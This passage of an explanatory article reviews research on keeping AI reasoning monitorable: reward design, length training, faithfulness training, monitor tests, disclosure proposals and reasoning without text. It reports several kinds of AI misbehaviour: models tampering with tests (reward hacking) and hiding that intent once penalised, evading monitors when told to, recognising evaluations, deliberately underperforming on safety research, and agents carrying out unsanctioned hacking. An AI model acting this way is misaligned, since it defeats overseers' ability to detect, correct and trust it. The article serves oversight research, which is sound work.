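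$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 0.43,$$

which is only slightly lower than the original 50%. Under the same assumptions, a mention would settle the matter. In practice it is weaker evidence than that, because a model can mention a hint and then reject it.

The user also needs to know whether she is reading the original reasoning or a summary, which some companies show instead. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation and changes of direction, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The argument from necessity applies only to the original, because the model computed its answer from that text.

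## Proposals for keeping a model's reasoning open to view

Reading a chain of thought helps with oversight only while models need to write their reasoning down and training doesn't push them to disguise it. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that these conditions might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. More specific proposals now cover how to train models, what to publish and which network designs to avoid.

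### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

The simplest proposal is that developers should not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Suppose a model that is learning to program sometimes tampers with the tests that score its code, and writes "I'll just change the test" before it does so. Such tampering is called reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task. If developers penalise the sentence, the model will write it less often, but it can still get the reward by tampering without mentioning it.

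Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised in this way learned to hide their intent and kept hacking, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Google reported a similar result in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that rewarded the reasoning text and was not part of any released model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that didn't expose the reasoning to the reward, so rewarding the reasoning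 text probably caused the drop in mentions.

The drawback of this proposal is that developers can't use training to clean up reasoning they dislike. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning that they leave out of the answer. A company that doesn't train its models to omit such text has a reason to keep it from the public.

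Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the reasoning of some models during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

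### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers also train models to be brief. Some researchers feared that this training, which directly targets only length, would lead models to cut the parts that matter. In October 2026 Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three small open models. They used a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

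They measured faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' score, the share of a predictor's mistakes that an explanation removes. The score fell in 11 of the 15 settings they compared, but one model's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% while its reasoning became 65% shorter.

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently, not from missing information. Before this training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a length target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers about those patients, about half of those about prediabetic patients, and a quarter of those about patients with normal glucose. The reasoning still emphasised glucose, but a reader could no longer use it to predict the answer, and the score on this task fell from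 76.7% to 11.8%.

Monitorability held up better. Another model that read only the shortened reasoning could still tell when a user's political views or other preferences had swayed an answer. It had more trouble with misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim about what most doctors diagnose, but mainly when the reasoning was heavily compressed. These results suggest that developers can save money on reasoning and still oversee it, if they check each model afterwards. The results don't cover long tasks in which models act on their own.

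### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Some researchers want to reward the content of the reasoning after all, but for being informative instead of looking good. Hase and Potts (2026) proposed one such method in February, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In its main version, it works like this:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The counterfactual is the same question without the cue.
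2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the simulator is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
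5. Training makes the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss for one question $x$ is

$$L = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\,\log\bigl(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $r^+$ and $y^+$ are a faithful text and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are an unfaithful text and its answer. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing only the answer. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss encourages the model to report the professor's influence when there was any and not to report it otherwise, but it doesn't discourage the model from relying on the professor.

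Hase and Potts tried this on models with up to 235 billion parameters, holding out six kinds of cue for testing. The training improved a monitor's accuracy at detecting the influence of cues by 35 percentage points, and it worked better than asking the model for faithful reasoning. The simulator's accuracy rose by only two points on more general counterfactuals, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer.

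The gap between 35 points and two suggests that the models mainly learned to report one kind of influence. A model could do this by learning which cues usually sway it, so the gain in behavioural faithfulness does not necessarily mean a gain in mechanistic faithfulness.

The method penalises a model for omitting a cue that changed its answer, so it does not encourage concealment as penalising mentions of a hack does. This difference is important because the method may also seem to break the rule against rewarding the look of reasoning. The protection covers only influences that the researchers think to vary.

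Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Their method needs no monitor or simulator. They report better monitorability in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor. In principle, though, reasoning can score well just by stating the answer, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn what caused the answer.

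### Testing what a monitor can detect

Developers need a way to measure monitorability to tell whether any of these methods works. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposes three kinds of test. In each, a second model, the monitor, tries to detect some property of the first model's behaviour.

*Intervention tests* change the input and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect. The difficulty is that nobody can be sure which answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that favours D. The hint must be responsible for at least

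$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the D answers in the second group. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share of them. The true share may be higher, so a monitor with full marks may still have missed some cases.

*Process tests* use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travelled and how long it lives. Physicists listed three methods, each using a particular result from relativity. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of it in the text.

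*Outcome-property tests* check whether a monitor can detect something that researchers can establish from the result alone. For example, if a model's code passes the tests for an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated.

The main score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

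A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Intervention tests use a version of this score that accounts for uncertainty about causes.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only a model's reasoning did much better than monitors given only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which would be about as capable and easier to monitor but would cost more to run. Guan and colleagues call this extra cost a monitorability tax. They released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* in April 2026, so outsiders can run many of the tests themselves.

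### What developers would have to publish

Davies and Bearman want developers to report such measurements regularly. They considered 21 possible disclosures and chose five, each for a condition that monitoring depends on:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The original reasoning and relevant design details, to approved outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
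| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone |

Their audit covers what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed uplift but only partly disclosed the other four. The companies also define and test these things differently, so readers can't use the figures to rank their models.

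Publishing information about a model's reasoning is easier than changing how the model works, although access to the original reasoning could help competitors train their own models. Without the right measurement, a problem can go unnoticed for months. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when it was released because no test for it existed yet.

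Davies and Bearman acknowledge that disclosure doesn't oblige a company to fix the problems it reports. OpenAI published poor results for GPT-6 Astra, received considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

### Reasoning without text

Central to all these proposals is the necessity argument, that a model must write down intermediate results when a problem takes too many steps. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) applies it to many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour, because they would take a lot of reasoning. But the argument depends on how the network works, which developers can change.

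Suppose an ordinary transformer has 60 layers. It can carry out at most 60 layers of computation in a row before it has to write a token. A looped transformer sends the activation through some of the layers repeatedly. If $h_t$ is the activation after $t$ passes and $g$ is what the repeated layers compute, then

$$h_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

If 20 of a network's 60 layers repeat ten times, the network runs 240 layers of computation before producing each token. It can carry a result from the end of one pass through the repeated layers to the start of the next without writing anything. Some research models go further and feed an activation back in place of the next written token.

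Such designs are tempting because a token chosen from 100,000 options carries only about 17 bits, while an activation may contain thousands of numbers. Avoiding these designs may make a model slower or less capable, so a developer may hesitate to do so if competitors won't. Davies and Bearman describe two responses. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and have outsiders verify the figure. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest preserving transparent designs through commitments by developers or possibly regulation.

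According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra uses this kind of repetition, also called recurrent depth. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

A ban on looped designs would slow the loss of written reasoning but probably not stop it, because better training also lets a model with the ordinary design do more in each pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without text to perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training can do more without writing, and the main aim of that stage is to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of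 the link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

### What has happened in the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AISI suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold.

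Most of the drop in monitorability arose because Astra's reasoning was often shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, most of the difference disappeared. A difference remained in two sets of tests, one of which added a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning looked like an independent argument. However, Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so a final answer can reveal more about what influenced it than the reasoning does.

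Astra is also better at changing features of its reasoning on request, an ability called controllability. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Controllability rose during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant degree. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is therefore not enough to keep controllability from rising. In November OpenAI reported that ordinary reward training and model-written training data can both increase controllability, and said it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

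The other companies' findings are milder. According to Davies and Bearman, Google described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Google also found that, after adjusting for length, Argon could control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Cheng's point about how much control the older model had makes this less reassuring. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. In Anthropic's internal tests, however, unfaithful reasoning was less common in more powerful models. On 2 December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

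### Whether more capable models are worth the loss

Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on models getting safer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If a model misbehaves less, monitors have less to catch. One could also argue that written reasoning was always incomplete, and that the new designs may bring benefits, such as better medical research, that matter more than a partial record.

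The weakness in this case is that some evidence about whether models are safe comes from reading their reasoning. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that, at one high reasoning setting, the model wrote about being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have lacked this reason to doubt the good behaviour it saw.

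Some kinds of misbehaviour are also hard to identify from actions alone. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research, which looks much like a model that isn't good at it. The model's reasoning could show which it is. After OpenAI's agents carried out unsanctioned hacking that involved the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that monitoring their reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running.

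OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit models that don't depend on their written reasoning. The company is looking into monitors that read activations and into training models to confess. Tools that translate activations into English are another possible fallback, but their output still includes made-up details. None of these methods has yet proved able to replace readable reasoning, so it would be reckless to give it up on the assumption that one will. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues more broadly that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise.

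That principle is too strict to apply to every use. A mathematician who can check a proof loses little if the model found it without writing anything readable. Unreadable reasoning is a much greater problem in an agent that works for hours with access to a company's systems, where a harmful choice may look like a mistake. For such work, the monitorability tax is worth accepting as long as a smaller model that reasons at length can still do the job.

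OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders can hold it to this only if they know the limit and can measure how close each new model comes to it.
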